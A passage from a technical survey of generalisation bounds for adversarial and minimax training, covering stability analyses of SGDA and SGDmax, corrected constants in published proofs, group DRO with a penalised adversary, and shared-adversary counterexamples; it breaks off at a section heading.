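For a ReLU network, no quadratic penalty is large enough to make the adversary's problem strongly concave. The slope of max(v, 0) jumps from 0 to 1 at v = 0, and a quadratic penalty cannot cancel this jump because its slope changes continuously. For example, take max(v, 0) as the loss, (γ/2)(v − z)² as the penalty and z = −1/(2γ) as the training example. The adversary maximises the loss minus the penalty. This difference is 0 both at v = z, where the two terms are 0, and at v = 1/(2γ), where they both equal 1/(2γ). Both points are optimal, so the adversary's choice jumps by 1/γ as z passes −1/(2γ). Increasing γ shortens this jump but does not remove it.

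Computation is also harder. Using a reduction from Katz and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. The result concerns worst-case weights and a fixed limit on each input coordinate, so it does not show that trained networks are hard to attack or defend. But unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the true maximum for every ReLU network, and a certificate requires that maximum.

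They replace ReLUs with ELUs or sigmoids so that the smoothness constant is finite and the theory applies in principle. The constant can still exceed a million, as the MNIST results show.

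## Bounds from the stability of gradient descent ascent

Bounds based on algorithmic stability avoid the factor of √d that makes the theorem of Sinha and colleagues uninformative for large networks. Farnia and Ozdaglar derive such bounds for problems that are nonconvex in w and strongly concave in v. They assume that f has slope at most G and smoothness constant L, and that the maximal loss φ(w; z) lies between 0 and 1. The expected generalisation gap after T training steps is then at most of order T^a/n, where the exponent a is below 1 and depends on how the algorithm treats the adversary.

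They compare two algorithms. At step t, both draw one training example z at random and move the model with step size c/t, where c is a constant. SGDmax first solves the adversary's problem for that example:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (c/t)·∇_w f(w_t, v⋆(w_t; z); z).

SGDA, short for stochastic gradient descent ascent, keeps a running v and moves both variables once:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (c/t)·∇_w f(w_t, v_t; z),
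v_{t+1} = v_t + (r²c/t)·∇_v f(w_t, v_t; z).

The adversary's step size is r² times the model's, with r between 1 and κ. The exponents in the theorem are

a = (κ/2 + 1)cL / ((κ/2 + 1)cL + 1) for SGDmax,
a = (r + 1)cL / ((r + 1)cL + 1) for SGDA.

The condition number κ appears only in the first. Farnia and Ozdaglar conclude from this that SGDA should generalise better when the two players learn at similar speeds.

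### Replacing one example

With a per-example adversary, SGDmax is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the maximal loss φ(w; z), because by Danskin's theorem the gradient in its update is the gradient of φ(w; z) at w_t. Hardt, Recht and Singer analysed stochastic gradient descent on nonconvex losses in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016), and their argument applies here if φ is bounded, has slope at most G and is smooth. Let L_φ be the smoothness constant of φ.

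Let S and S′ be two samples that differ in one example. SGDmax is run on both from the same starting point, drawing the same positions in the same order. After t steps, the two models are w_t and w′_t, and the distance between them is δ_t. The first section showed that the expected gap is an average of differences between the losses of two such models on a fresh example, so it is enough to bound the expected value of |φ(w_T; z) − φ(w′_T; z)| for every z.

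The two runs are identical until they draw the position at which the samples differ. Each draw selects it with probability 1/n, so the probability of selecting it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. When this happens, the proof bounds the difference between the losses by 1, since both lie between 0 and 1. These cases therefore contribute at most t₀/n to the expected difference.

Otherwise δ is still 0 after t₀ steps. From then on, each step does one of two things:

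- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. Their gradients differ by at most L_φ·δ_t, so the distance grows at most by the factor 1 + cL_φ/t.
- With probability 1/n, they use different examples. Each model moves by at most cG/t, so the distance grows by at most 2cG/t.

On average, therefore,

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + cL_φ/t)·E[δ_t] + 2cG/(nt).

A difference that enters at step t is multiplied by all the later growth factors. Since 1 + x ≤ e^x and the sum of 1/k from t + 1 to T is at most ln(T/t), their product is at most (T/t)^(cL_φ). Adding up the contributions from every step after t₀ gives

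E[δ_T] ≤ (2cG/n)·Σ_{t>t₀} (1/t)·(T/t)^(cL_φ) ≤ (2G/(nL_φ))·(T/t₀)^(cL_φ).

A distance δ_T between the models changes the loss by at most Gδ_T. Together with the early hits, this yields

expected gap ≤ t₀/n + (2G²/(nL_φ))·(T/t₀)^(cL_φ).

The number t₀ appears only in the proof, so we may choose it freely. A larger t₀ makes an early hit more likely, but it also excludes the first steps, which are the largest and leave the most time for a difference to grow. Setting the derivative in t₀ to zero gives

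t₀ = (2cG²)^(1/(cL_φ+1))·T^(cL_φ/(cL_φ+1)),

up to rounding. At this value the second term is 1/(cL_φ) times the first, and the bound becomes

expected gap ≤ (1 + 1/(cL_φ))·t₀/n.

Its dependence on T and n is T^a/n with a = cL_φ/(cL_φ + 1).

Farnia and Ozdaglar insert L_φ = L(1 + κ/2), which produces the exponent in their theorem. This constant is too small. In the 2020 version of the paper, the proof reaches the correct value L√(1 + κ²) and then simplifies it with the inequality √(1 + x) ≤ 1 + x/2. With x = κ² that gives 1 + κ²/2, and the proof has κ/2 instead. The function wv − (μ/2)v² from the first section is a counterexample. For μ = 0.01, κ is about 100 and the primal function has curvature 100 near zero, whereas L(1 + κ/2) is only 51. The constant L(1 + κ) from the first section is safe, and it changes the exponent for SGDmax to

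a = (κ + 1)cL / ((κ + 1)cL + 1).

### What each assumption contributes

The proof uses the slope bound G twice. First, G limits how far the replaced example can push the two models apart when a run draws it. Without this limit, a single unusual example could move the model by any amount. Second, G turns the final distance between the models into a bound on the difference in their losses.

Smoothness and strong concavity of f together make φ smooth. This matters whenever both runs use the same example, which happens on almost every step. Suppose φ has a kink, as in the earlier example φ(w) = |w|, and the two models are at ε and −ε. Their gradients are 1 and −1, so a step of c/t moves them to ε − c/t and c/t − ε. Even when ε is tiny, the distance between them jumps from 2ε to almost 2c/t. The proof must then allow an increase of 2cG/t at every step, instead of only with probability 1/n. These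 increases sum to 2cG·ln(T/t₀), which does not shrink as the sample grows. For this reason Farnia and Ozdaglar give no bound for SGDmax without strong concavity.

The proof uses the bound on the maximal loss to handle runs that draw the differing example early. If the loss were unbounded, the proof would have to follow the distance between the two runs from the first step, and the bound would grow like T^(cL_φ)/n. The benefit of boundedness depends on cL_φ. Take n = 50,000 examples and T = 500,000 steps, which is ten passes over the data at one example per step. Boundedness lowers the rate from 0.0003 to 0.0002 at cL_φ = 0.2, and from about 6 × 10²³ to 1.1 at cL_φ = 5. Restricting the models to a set of diameter D would serve the same purpose, because the losses of two models could then differ by at most GD.

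Boundedness serves a different purpose here than in the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, where it keeps the sample average close to its mean.

The analysis also assumes a decreasing step size, which practitioners often do not use. With a constant step size η, the product of the growth factors is about e^(ηL_φT) instead of a power of T, which gives e^500 when ηL_φ = 0.001 and T = 500,000.

### Why κ is missing from the SGDA bound

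In SGDA the adversary's variable has a history of its own, so the proof has to follow two distances. Let p_t be the distance between the two models at step t and q_t the distance between the two running values of v. When both runs draw the same example,

p_{t+1} ≤ (1 + cL/t)·p_t + (cL/t)·q_t,
q_{t+1} ≤ q_t + (r²cL/t)·p_t.

The first line uses smoothness. The second also uses concavity. A gradient ascent step of size at most 2/L on a smooth concave function does not increase the distance between two points, so q grows only because the models differ.

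Farnia and Ozdaglar write the coefficients as a 2 × 2 matrix and bound its largest eigenvalue. A weighted sum reaches the same exponent with less work. Let D_t = r·p_t + q_t. Adding r times the first line to the second gives

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + (cL/t)·[(r + r²)·p_t + r·q_t] ≤ (1 + (r + 1)cL/t)·D_t.

So (r + 1)L takes the place of L_φ. When the examples differ, D grows by at most a further 2r(r + 1)cG/t. The rest of the argument is as before, and the result is

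expected gap ≤ t₀/n + (2G²/(nL))·(T/t₀)^((r+1)cL).

The original proof has 12 in place of the 2 here. It relies on a bound on how close to parallel the matrix's eigenvectors can be, and that bound fails for large r. The weighted sum shows that the exponent is still correct.

This derivation does not use strong concavity. Strong concavity would shrink q_t slightly at each step, but the proof ignores this, so the same bound holds for μ = 0. Another theorem in the same paper drops concavity altogether. If both step sizes are at most c/t and f itself lies between 0 and 1, SGDA has a gap of order T^a/n with a = cL/(cL + 1), where L limits the joint change in both gradients in the Euclidean norm. For equal step sizes, this exponent is smaller than the one in the theorem for strongly concave problems, which has 2cL in place of cL. The strongly concave theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee despite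 its stronger assumption, because its proof bounds the movements of w and v separately and recombining them loosens the bound. The strongly concave theorem has the smaller exponent only when r² exceeds r + 1, that is, when the adversary's steps are more than about 2.6 times as large as the model's.

The stability proof for SGDmax requires strong concavity, which introduces a factor of κ in the exponent, while the proof for SGDA does not require it. SGDA may still need strong concavity to converge.

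### What the two bounds can tell us

The numbers look decisive at first. Take cL = 0.1 and κ = 100 with the same n and T as above, and compute T^a/n without the constants in front:

| Algorithm | Value of a/(1 − a) | T^a/n |
|---|---|---|
| SGDA, r = 1 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| SGDA, r = 10 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| SGDA, r = 100 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| SGDmax, exponent as published in 2020 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| SGDmax, corrected exponent | 10.1 | 3.1 |

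At equal step sizes, the figure for SGDA is thousands of times smaller than the one for SGDmax. Including the constants narrows the ratio somewhat. If G² = L, including them raises the first figure to about 0.002 with the published constant of 12 and leaves both SGDmax figures above 1.

But both figures are only upper bounds. If the assumptions hold, the SGDA bound guarantees a small gap for SGDA. The SGDmax bound guarantees nothing, because the maximal loss lies between 0 and 1 and the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. SGDmax may generalise just as well, and its bound may be large only because the proof assumes that the two models move apart at every step as fast as L_φ allows. Showing that SGDA generalises better would require a lower bound on the gap of SGDmax in the same problem.

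Another major reason the figure for SGDA is small is that training moves the model only a short distance. The step sizes c/t sum to about 13.7c over 500,000 steps. With cL = 0.1, this is about 1.4/L, so the whole run can move the model only about as far as one or two gradient steps of size 1/L. A model that has barely moved from its starting point can have a small generalisation gap and still have a high robust risk.

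Convergence theory also gives a reason to use unequal step sizes. The earlier version of *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019), by Lin and colleagues, describes SGDA with unequal step sizes as particularly popular because it reduces cycling in practice. Their convergence guarantee for the strongly concave case makes the adversary's step larger by a factor of order κ², which corresponds to r of order κ. The table shows that at r = κ the exponent for SGDA equals the corrected exponent for SGDmax. Farnia and Ozdaglar place this break-even point at r = κ/2, so with the correction SGDA keeps its advantage over a wider range of step sizes than they claimed. However, the advantage still ends at about the value of r where the convergence guarantee begins to apply.

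### Adversarial training restarts the perturbation

In most adversarial training, the adversary computes a new perturbation for every example. It starts at the unperturbed input or a random point nearby, takes a fixed number K of ascent steps, and discards the perturbation after the model's update. SGDA as written above instead carries v over from one example to the next, so the model trains on the current image with a perturbation built up on earlier images.

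If v really is a single perturbation for all images, SGDA moves it towards the maximum of the average loss, whereas a per-example adversary maximises the loss on each image separately. In the first section's example f = zv − v²/2, v would fluctuate around 0 instead of following z. A bound on the gap still holds for the resulting model, but SGDA has not trained it against the per-example adversary.

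Letting v contain a separate perturbation for each example can repair the match. SGDA then updates only the perturbation for the example it has drawn and keeps it until it draws that example again. In ten passes over the data, each perturbation gets about ten ascent steps, spread over the whole run. The objective at each step is now constant in all the other perturbations, so it is not strongly concave in v and the theorem's assumption fails. The SGDA bound still holds because its derivation requires only concavity.

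For the usual method with restarts, we need to bound how much the perturbation after K steps depends on the model. Ozdaglar and colleagues do this as part of another proof. Suppose the ascent steps have size 1/L and the loss is concave in v. Two models at distance δ then give gradients in v that differ by at most Lδ, so each ascent step adds at most δ to the distance between the two perturbations. Since both perturbations start from the same point, they are at most Kδ apart after K steps. If the loss is strongly concave, each step also shrinks the existing distance by the factor 1 − 1/κ, so the total stays below κδ.

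Ozdaglar and colleagues apply this to a shared adversary, but the same steps work for a single example. The gradient that moves the model then changes by at most L(1 + K)δ, or L(1 + κ)δ if κ is smaller than K. Putting this constant in place of L_φ in the argument of Hardt and colleagues gives

a = (m + 1)cL / ((m + 1)cL + 1), where m is the smaller of K and κ.

One ascent step thus gives the same exponent as SGDA with equal step sizes. In the numerical example, ten steps give 0.02, and a hundred or more give 3.1, the same as SGDmax. On this account, more ascent steps weaken the guarantee because they let a small difference between models grow into a large difference between perturbations. Simultaneous updating is only one way to keep the number of steps low. However, a short ascent also produces weak perturbations, and a model trained against them may do badly against strong ones. The calculation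 also assumes that the loss is concave in the perturbation, which is doubtful for neural networks unless perturbations are heavily penalised. Bounds for adversarial training within a norm ball cannot rely on this assumption.

### Which risk the theorem bounds

The 2020 version of the paper is inconsistent about the order of maximum and average. It defines the risk as the maximum of the average loss, R_S(w) = max_v F_S(w, v), which describes an adversary shared by all examples. Its proof that stability bounds the generalisation gap instead starts from the average of the maximal losses, (1/n) Σ max_v f(w, v; z_i). The two are equal for a per-example adversary, so the theorem applies to adversarial training, but the proof does not cover a shared adversary.

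According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, who share an author with the paper, the version published in 2021 gives a more careful statement with two cases. If the maximum and the average can be exchanged, a stable algorithm's gap is at most its stability constant. If they cannot be exchanged but f is strongly concave in v, the bound is larger by a factor of about κ.

The same proof has a smaller gap. The definition of stability it uses fixes v first and then averages over the algorithm's random choices, but the proof requires the largest difference over v within each run, which can be larger for a randomised algorithm. This gap does not affect the bounds for SGDA and SGDmax, because their proofs control the change in φ itself.

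### Experiments on Gaussian data and GANs

Farnia and Ozdaglar ran their first experiments on problems that are convex in w. They drew n = 1,000 examples z from a standard normal distribution in 50 dimensions and used the objective

f(w, v; z) = ⟨w, z − v⟩ + (μ/2)(‖w‖² − ‖v‖²)

with μ = 0.1 and with both w and v limited to length 100. The adversary's best answer here does not depend on z, so shared and per-example adversaries coincide. The gap is ⟨w, E[z] − z̄⟩, where z̄ is the average of the sample. Over 20,000 steps of constant size 0.02 the gap stayed bounded. It tended to zero when each step used all the data, and it did not fall below an amplitude of about 0.2 when each step used one example.

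This agrees with their theorem for strongly convex–strongly-concave problems, which gives nearly the same bound for SGDA and SGDmax. For constant step size α, and with the same slope bound G for both,

expected gap ≤ 2G²/((μ − αL²/2)·n) for SGDA,
expected gap ≤ 2G²/(μn) for SGDmax.

Neither bound grows with T, but the agreement is weak evidence because these bounds are very loose in the experiment. With v allowed to reach length 100, G is at least 100 and the first bound exceeds 200. The sample average typically has length √(50/1,000) ≈ 0.22, so the limit on w alone keeps the gap below about 22.

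Setting μ = 0 in the objective leaves ⟨w, z − v⟩, which is linear in each variable, and SGDA then spirals outwards. Each step that uses all the data multiplies both the distance from the centre and the distance between two runs on slightly different samples by √(1 + α²). At α = 0.02, both distances grow by a factor of about 20 in 15,000 steps. In the experiment, SGDA's gap grew exponentially for roughly that long, until the variables reached the limit of 100, and then oscillated with an amplitude of 6.2. This case shows that an algorithm can ruin generalisation, and that strong concavity in v together with strong convexity in w prevents this.

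The proximal point method kept the gap below 0.5 on the same linear problem. Each step solves a small minimax problem that penalises both players for moving away from their current positions. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the method's gap grows at most linearly in T for every convex–concave problem that meets their slope and smoothness conditions. Choosing T to balance this growth against the optimisation error gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. SGDmax's gap also did not grow as SGDA's did, except on the linear problem when each step used all the data. Fully solving the adversary's problem was therefore harmless in most of these runs, and it did better than simultaneous updating on the linear problem with one example per step.

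The other experiments concern generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained networks with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training and 10,000 test images) and on the face photographs of CelebA (160,000 training and 40,000 test images). They limited the norm of each layer of the discriminator so that it could come near its optimum in a reasonable number of steps. One version of the training alternated single updates of the two networks, and the other gave the discriminator, which is the maximising player, 100 updates for each update of the generator, to approximate SGDmax. Both ran for 100,000 iterations with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

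With single updates, the minimax risk on test images stayed close to that on training images for both datasets. With 100 updates, a considerable gap had opened after 30,000 iterations, and it widened until about 60,000. The test risk then fluctuated, and Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest this may be because 100 steps were no longer enough to follow the optimal discriminator. The generated CIFAR-10 images looked sharper with single updates, while the CelebA images were of similar quality with either method.

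These results fit the prediction, but they have another explanation. The second version gave the maximising player 100 times as many updates on the same training images and raised its learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005. A network that trains this much longer on a fixed sample has more opportunity to memorise it, however stable the minimising player is. The experiment also departs from the theorem in most respects. The objective is not concave in the discriminator's weights, Adam's step sizes do not fall like c/t, and the discriminator is a shared adversary, since the same weights are used for all the images.

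Farnia and Ozdaglar say in the published abstract that their analysis "suggests the superiority of GDA" at similar learning rates. For adversarial training, this claim rests only on a comparison of upper bounds, because none of the experiments uses adversarial training. A direct test would be to train the same classifier with different numbers of ascent steps per update until each version reaches the same empirical robust risk, then compare their robust risks on new images under the same strong attack.

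## One adversary for the whole dataset

The proofs in the last two sections concern an adversary that acts on each example separately. In group DRO, a single adversary sets weights for whole groups of data, so the empirical robust risk is not an average over examples. A model with a small generalisation gap can also still be far from the best one. Strong concavity helps with both problems.

### Group weights as the adversary

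Group DRO trains a model to do well on the worst of several known groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies it to tasks such as telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appear in front of water. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that relies on the background has a low average error but fails on waterbirds photographed on land.

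Let ℓ_g(w) be the expected loss on group g, for g = 1, …, k, and let q_g be the weight that the adversary gives to that group. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Plain group DRO maximises Σ q_g·ℓ_g(w). This is linear in q, so the maximum is simply the largest group loss. To make the problem strongly concave, we can penalise the adversary for moving away from the uniform weights u = (1/k, …, 1/k):

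F(w, q) = Σ q_g·ℓ_g(w) − (λ/2)‖q − u‖².

The penalty curves downwards by λ in every direction and the rest is linear in q, so μ = λ. If z contains one example z_g from each group, F is the average over z of

f(w, q; z) = Σ q_g·loss(w; z_g) − (λ/2)‖q − u‖².

Real datasets have groups of unequal size. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data, we can instead draw single examples and multiply the loss of each example from group g by q_g/p_g. This gives the same F, but the slope of the objective for a single example can grow by a factor of 1/p_g. The rarest group in the bird dataset has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so this factor is about 86.

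Take two groups with losses 0.6 and 0.2, and let the weights be ½ + t and ½ − t. The adversary maximises

0.4 + 0.4t − λt²,

which gives t = 0.2/λ as long as t stays below ½. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the value is 0.44. At λ = 0.1 the formula would give t = 2, so the adversary puts all its weight on the worse group and the value is 0.6 − 0.025 = 0.575. A large λ thus gives almost the plain average of the two losses, 0.4, and a small one almost the worst-group loss, 0.6.

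Write D for the difference between the two group losses. For |D| ≤ λ, the primal function is

R(w) = ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + D²/(4λ).

The term D² is the square of a difference between two averages, and no average over single examples can reproduce it. Suppose the losses of 0.6 and 0.2 are error rates, λ = 1 and the sample has n examples from each group. The sampled difference D_S has variance (0.24 + 0.16)/n, so the average of D_S² is 0.16 + 0.4/n, and the average of R_S(w) is 0.44 + 0.1/n. For a fixed model, the empirical robust risk is therefore too high on average, whereas with a per-example adversary its average would be exactly right.

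The examples also affect each other's weights. With ten examples per group, one more error in the worse group raises D_S from 0.4 to 0.5 and that group's weight from 0.7 to 0.75. This changes every example's weight in the model's next gradient.

### A stability bound with the factor 1 + κ

Lei, Yang, Yang and Ying (2021) adapt the stability argument to shared adversaries in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*. As before, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample S with z_i replaced by a fresh example, and let the algorithm A be ε-stable. Write w = A(S) and w⁽ⁱ⁾ = A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), and let v⋆(w) be the adversary's best response to w on the population, not on the sample.

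As in the first section's argument, w and w⁽ⁱ⁾ have the same expected robust risk, and z_i can serve as a fresh test example for w⁽ⁱ⁾. It can also do so for v⋆(w⁽ⁱ⁾), which depends on the sample only through w⁽ⁱ⁾:

E[R(w)] = E[R(w⁽ⁱ⁾)] = E[ f(w⁽ⁱ⁾, v⋆(w⁽ⁱ⁾); z_i) ].

Next, replace w⁽ⁱ⁾ by w. The model moves by ‖w⁽ⁱ⁾ − w‖, and because v⋆ is κ-Lipschitz, the adversary's answer moves by at most κ times as much. The value of f therefore changes by at most G(1 + κ)‖w⁽ⁱ⁾ − w‖. Averaging over i gives

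E[R(w)] ≤ E[F_S(w, v⋆(w))] + G(1 + κ)ε.

Finally, v⋆(w) is only one of the answers open to the adversary on the sample, so F_S(w, v⋆(w)) is at most R_S(w), and

expected gap ≤ G(1 + κ)ε.

The corresponding bound for a per-example adversary is Gε. The extra κGε appears because the adversary's response to the population depends on the trained model, which depends on all the data.

Ozdaglar and colleagues credit Farnia and Ozdaglar with the close variant G√(1 + κ²)·ε. It follows from the same steps if G bounds the change in f per unit of joint Euclidean distance, because the pair (w, v⋆(w)) moves at most √(1 + κ²) times as far as w. The two factors never differ by more than a factor of √2. Lei and colleagues call the original 2020 argument "not rigorous" because of the mix-up between maximum and average described in the previous section.

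The proof uses smoothness only to limit how fast v⋆ moves, and a gradient in v that changes slowly with w is enough for that. In group DRO, with one example from each group in z, this gradient consists of the k losses plus a term that does not involve w. If the loss has slope at most G₀ in w, the best weights move by at most √k·G₀/λ per unit of change in w, even for a ReLU network. However, the slope of f in q is the size of the losses, so a finite G requires a bounded loss in group DRO, although the theorem does not list this as a separate assumption. Lei and colleagues assume |f| ≤ M explicitly for a version that holds with high probability, which adds a term of order M/√n and some logarithms.

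Combining the bound with optimisation theory gives a limit on the robust risk itself. When f is convex in w and F is strongly concave in v, SGDA with T proportional to n and step size proportional to 1/√T comes within order κ/√n of the lowest robust risk. For nonconvex models, Lei and colleagues assume a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least proportional to the gap between the current and optimal values. Alternating updates of w and v then give a rate of n^(−a) with a = (cL + 1)/(2cL + 1), where c sets the step size. When the problem is badly conditioned, c must be large, so a falls towards ½.

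Some objectives are strongly concave in the shared adversary's variable without an added penalty. The AUC of a classifier is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With a squared loss, maximising the AUC becomes a minimax problem in which the adversary chooses a single number α for all the data, and the objective contains −α², so μ = 2. Lei and colleagues ran SGDA on this problem using two small datasets, with and without a change to one training example, and repeated the comparison 25 times. The distance between the two runs grew throughout training and was greater with larger steps. This agrees with their stability bounds, but they did not measure the generalisation gap.

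### A small gap with a poor model

In ordinary training, a small generalisation gap and a low training loss are enough to ensure a nearly optimal model. Ozdaglar and colleagues show that for a shared adversary they are not. In their example,

f(w, v; z) = w²/2 − w·(1 − zv + v²/(2n²)),

with w between 0 and 1 and v between −Bn and Bn for a large constant B. The data z are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, apart from a cut-off for extreme values.

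On the population the term zv averages to 0, so the adversary's best answer is v = 0. The robust risk is R(w) = w²/2 − w, which has its minimum of −½ at w = 1. On a sample, let s be the sum z₁ + … + z_n, which is close to a standard normal variable for every n. The adversary now chooses v = ns, and

R_S(w) = w²/2 − w + w·s²/2.

R_S(w) is never below R(w), so the generalisation gap is at most 0 for every model and every sample. But the additional term in R_S penalises large w, so R_S is smallest at w_S = 1 − s²/2, or at 0 if that is negative. For s = 1, training returns w = 0.5, whose robust risk is 0.125 above the minimum.

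Ozdaglar and colleagues state that the expected excess over the minimum is at least 0.02. Their proof contains a numerical error, but the claim is true, because integrating directly over s gives an expected excess of about 0.135. This excess is more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and the best model, and it does not shrink as n grows.

To see which step fails, split the excess risk into three parts:

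R(w) − min R = [R(w) − R_S(w)] + [R_S(w) − min R_S] + [min R_S − min R].

The parts are the generalisation gap, the optimisation error and the shift of the minimum. In ordinary training, R_S(w) is an unbiased estimate of R(w) for each fixed w, and the minimum of R_S is on average no higher than that of R, because training can exploit the noise in the sample. The expected shift is then at most 0, so we can drop it from an upper bound. A shared adversary exploits the noise to raise R_S, so the expected shift can be positive. In the example, the expected gap is about −0.101, the optimisation error is 0 and the shift is about 0.236, which add up to 0.135.

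Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore propose to study the primal gap, the distance of a model's risk from the lowest achievable risk:

Δ(w) = R(w) − min R,  Δ_S(w) = R_S(w) − min R_S.

The expected difference between Δ and Δ_S is the expected generalisation gap plus the expected shift, so it cannot be small in the example.

GANs can have the same problem. If the generator reproduces the true distribution exactly, the best discriminator on the population outputs ½ for every image. On a finite sample, a flexible discriminator can separate the real images from the generated ones without error, so even a perfect generator has a high empirical risk. Ozdaglar and colleagues argue that the shift stays bounded away from 0 unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They trained GANs on MNIST with either one or ten discriminator updates per generator update. Ten updates produced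 worse images and much larger discriminator weights. This fits their explanation that a fully trained discriminator fits the sample by moving far from its population optimum, although ten times as many updates could enlarge the weights for other reasons.

### Adversaries that are only concave

As μ approaches 0, the bound G(1 + κ)ε becomes infinite. Ozdaglar and colleagues avoid this by replacing the best answer v⋆(w) in the proof with an approximate one, the point that s steps of gradient ascent on F(w, ·) reach from a fixed start. This ascent is only a device for the proof, since nobody can run it without knowing the population. By the argument in the previous section, when two models are a distance δ apart, their approximate answers are at most sδ apart. Standard convergence theory puts the value of the approximate answer within LC²/s of the maximum, where C is the largest distance from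 the start to the nearest best answer, over all models. Hence

expected gap ≤ G(1 + s)ε + LC²/s.

More steps bring the approximate answer closer to the maximum but make it more sensitive to the model. The best compromise is s = C√(L/(Gε)), which gives

expected gap ≤ 2C√(GLε) + Gε.

For the primal gap they add a bound on the shift:

E[Δ(w) − Δ_S(w)] ≤ 2C√(GLε) + Gε + 4G⋆C_S/√n.

Here C_S is the sample counterpart of C, and G⋆ is the slope of f in v at the model with the lowest robust risk.

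Because of the square root, an algorithm with ε of order 1/n has a bound of order 1/√n without strong concavity, compared with κ/n with it. A simple example shows that the generalisation gap can be of order 1/√n without strong concavity. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f(w, v; z) = v(w − z), with w and v both between −1 and 1. The robust risk is |w| and the empirical robust risk is |w − z̄|, where z̄ is the average of the sample. Training returns w = z̄, which moves by at most 2/n when one example changes, so ε = 2/n. The expected gap is the average of |z̄|, which is about 0.80/√n, or 0.56√ε.

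Subtracting (μ/2)v² from f leaves the trained model at z̄ but changes its robust risk to z̄²/(2μ) when |z̄| ≤ μ. The expected gap is then about 1/(2μn). At n = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, the gap is 0.0005, compared with 0.008 without the penalty.

In the published supplement, Ozdaglar and colleagues give their own example with a gap of order √ε, so their bound is tight up to a logarithm. But the slope G in that example grows like 1/√ε and the objective is strongly concave with κ of order 1, so G(1 + κ)ε is also of order √ε. Unlike v(w − z), the example therefore does not separate concave adversaries from strongly concave ones.

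### What a fixed μ rules out

In the counterexample of Ozdaglar and colleagues, the objective's curvature in v is w/n². This is positive for every w above 0 but shrinks as the sample grows, so no fixed μ works for all sample sizes. The curvature also falls with n in their example of a constant gap for GDmax, the full-data version of SGDmax.

With a fixed μ, the shift has to vanish. Let w⋆ be the model with the lowest robust risk and v⋆ the adversary's best answer to it on the population. Neither depends on the sample. The minimum of R_S is at most R_S(w⋆), so it is enough to bound the maximum of F_S(w⋆, v) over v. By strong concavity,

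F_S(w⋆, v) ≤ F_S(w⋆, v⋆) + ⟨∇_v F_S(w⋆, v⋆), v − v⋆⟩ − (μ/2)‖v − v⋆‖².

Since v⋆ maximises F(w⋆, ·), the inner product of ∇_v F(w⋆, v⋆) with v − v⋆ is at most 0 for every allowed v. Subtracting it from the right side therefore keeps the inequality true and replaces the sample gradient by its error ξ = ∇_v F_S(w⋆, v⋆) − ∇_v F(w⋆, v⋆). The largest possible value of ⟨ξ, v − v⋆⟩ − (μ/2)‖v − v⋆‖² is ‖ξ‖²/(2μ), so

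R_S(w⋆) ≤ F_S(w⋆, v⋆) + ‖ξ‖²/(2μ).

Now take the average over samples. F_S(w⋆, v⋆) averages to F(w⋆, v⋆), which is min R. The error ξ is an average of n independent terms with mean 0, each coming from a gradient of length at most G, so the average of ‖ξ‖² is at most G²/n. The result is

E[min R_S − min R] ≤ G²/(2μn).

The proof does not need convexity in w, smoothness or a bounded maximal loss. Adding the stability bound gives

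E[R(w)] − min R ≤ G(1 + κ)ε + expected optimisation error + G²/(2μn).

With G and μ fixed, a stable algorithm that trains well therefore finds a nearly optimal model once n is much larger than G²/μ. Strong concavity rules out a shift that persists at every sample size, but the shift at a given sample size can still be large when μ is small. Lowering the penalty in proportion to 1/n as data accumulate removes the guarantee. In the counterexample, μ is 1/n² at w = 1 and the gradient in v has variance 1/n. With this variance in place of G², the bound is ½ for every n, and the true shift is 0.236.

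The two-group example shows that the constant ½ cannot be improved. The two weights must sum to 1, so they lie on a line, and only the part of the gradient along that line matters. Its variance is 0.2, which gives 0.2/(2n) = 0.1/n, exactly the excess found above at λ = 1.

When groups differ in size, the error in each group's loss depends on that group's size. The bird dataset has four groups with at least 56 examples each. If the loss is the error rate, its variance is at most ¼ in each group, and the expected shift is at most 4 · ¼/(2λ · 56), or about 0.009/λ, which is less than one percentage point at λ = 1. If group DRO generalises badly on such data with a penalty of this size, the generalisation gap must be the cause.

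### Theory from 2024 to 2026

In 2021, Lei and colleagues described removing the strong concavity assumption as an open problem, and the √ε bound of 2022 was one answer. Later stability papers have often kept the assumption. *Stability and Generalization for Distributed SGDA* (2024) bounds the generalisation of the excess robust risk for training spread over several machines, when the objective satisfies a PL condition in w and is strongly concave in v. *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) covers convex–concave problems on machines with no central server, but its generalisation theorem also assumes strong concavity in v.

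Another way to avoid the difficulty is to bound a different quantity. The weak primal–dual risk of a trained pair (w, v) is

max_{v′} E[F(w, v′)] − min_{w′} E[F(w′, v)],

where the averages run over training samples. The adversary has to commit to v′ before anyone draws the sample, so v′ cannot depend on the trained model and the factor κ disappears. Zeng and colleagues, for example, bound the generalisation gap of this risk by √(2E[G_S²])·ε + Lε²/2, where G_S² is an average squared gradient on the training sample.

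But the weak risk can be far below the robust risk. In the example v(w − z), training returns w = z̄. For any v′ fixed in advance, v′·z̄ averages to 0, so the maximum in the weak risk is 0, while the expected robust risk is about 0.80/√n. A bound on the weak risk therefore does not guarantee that a particular trained model performs well against the adversary's best response to it.

### Group DRO on images and text

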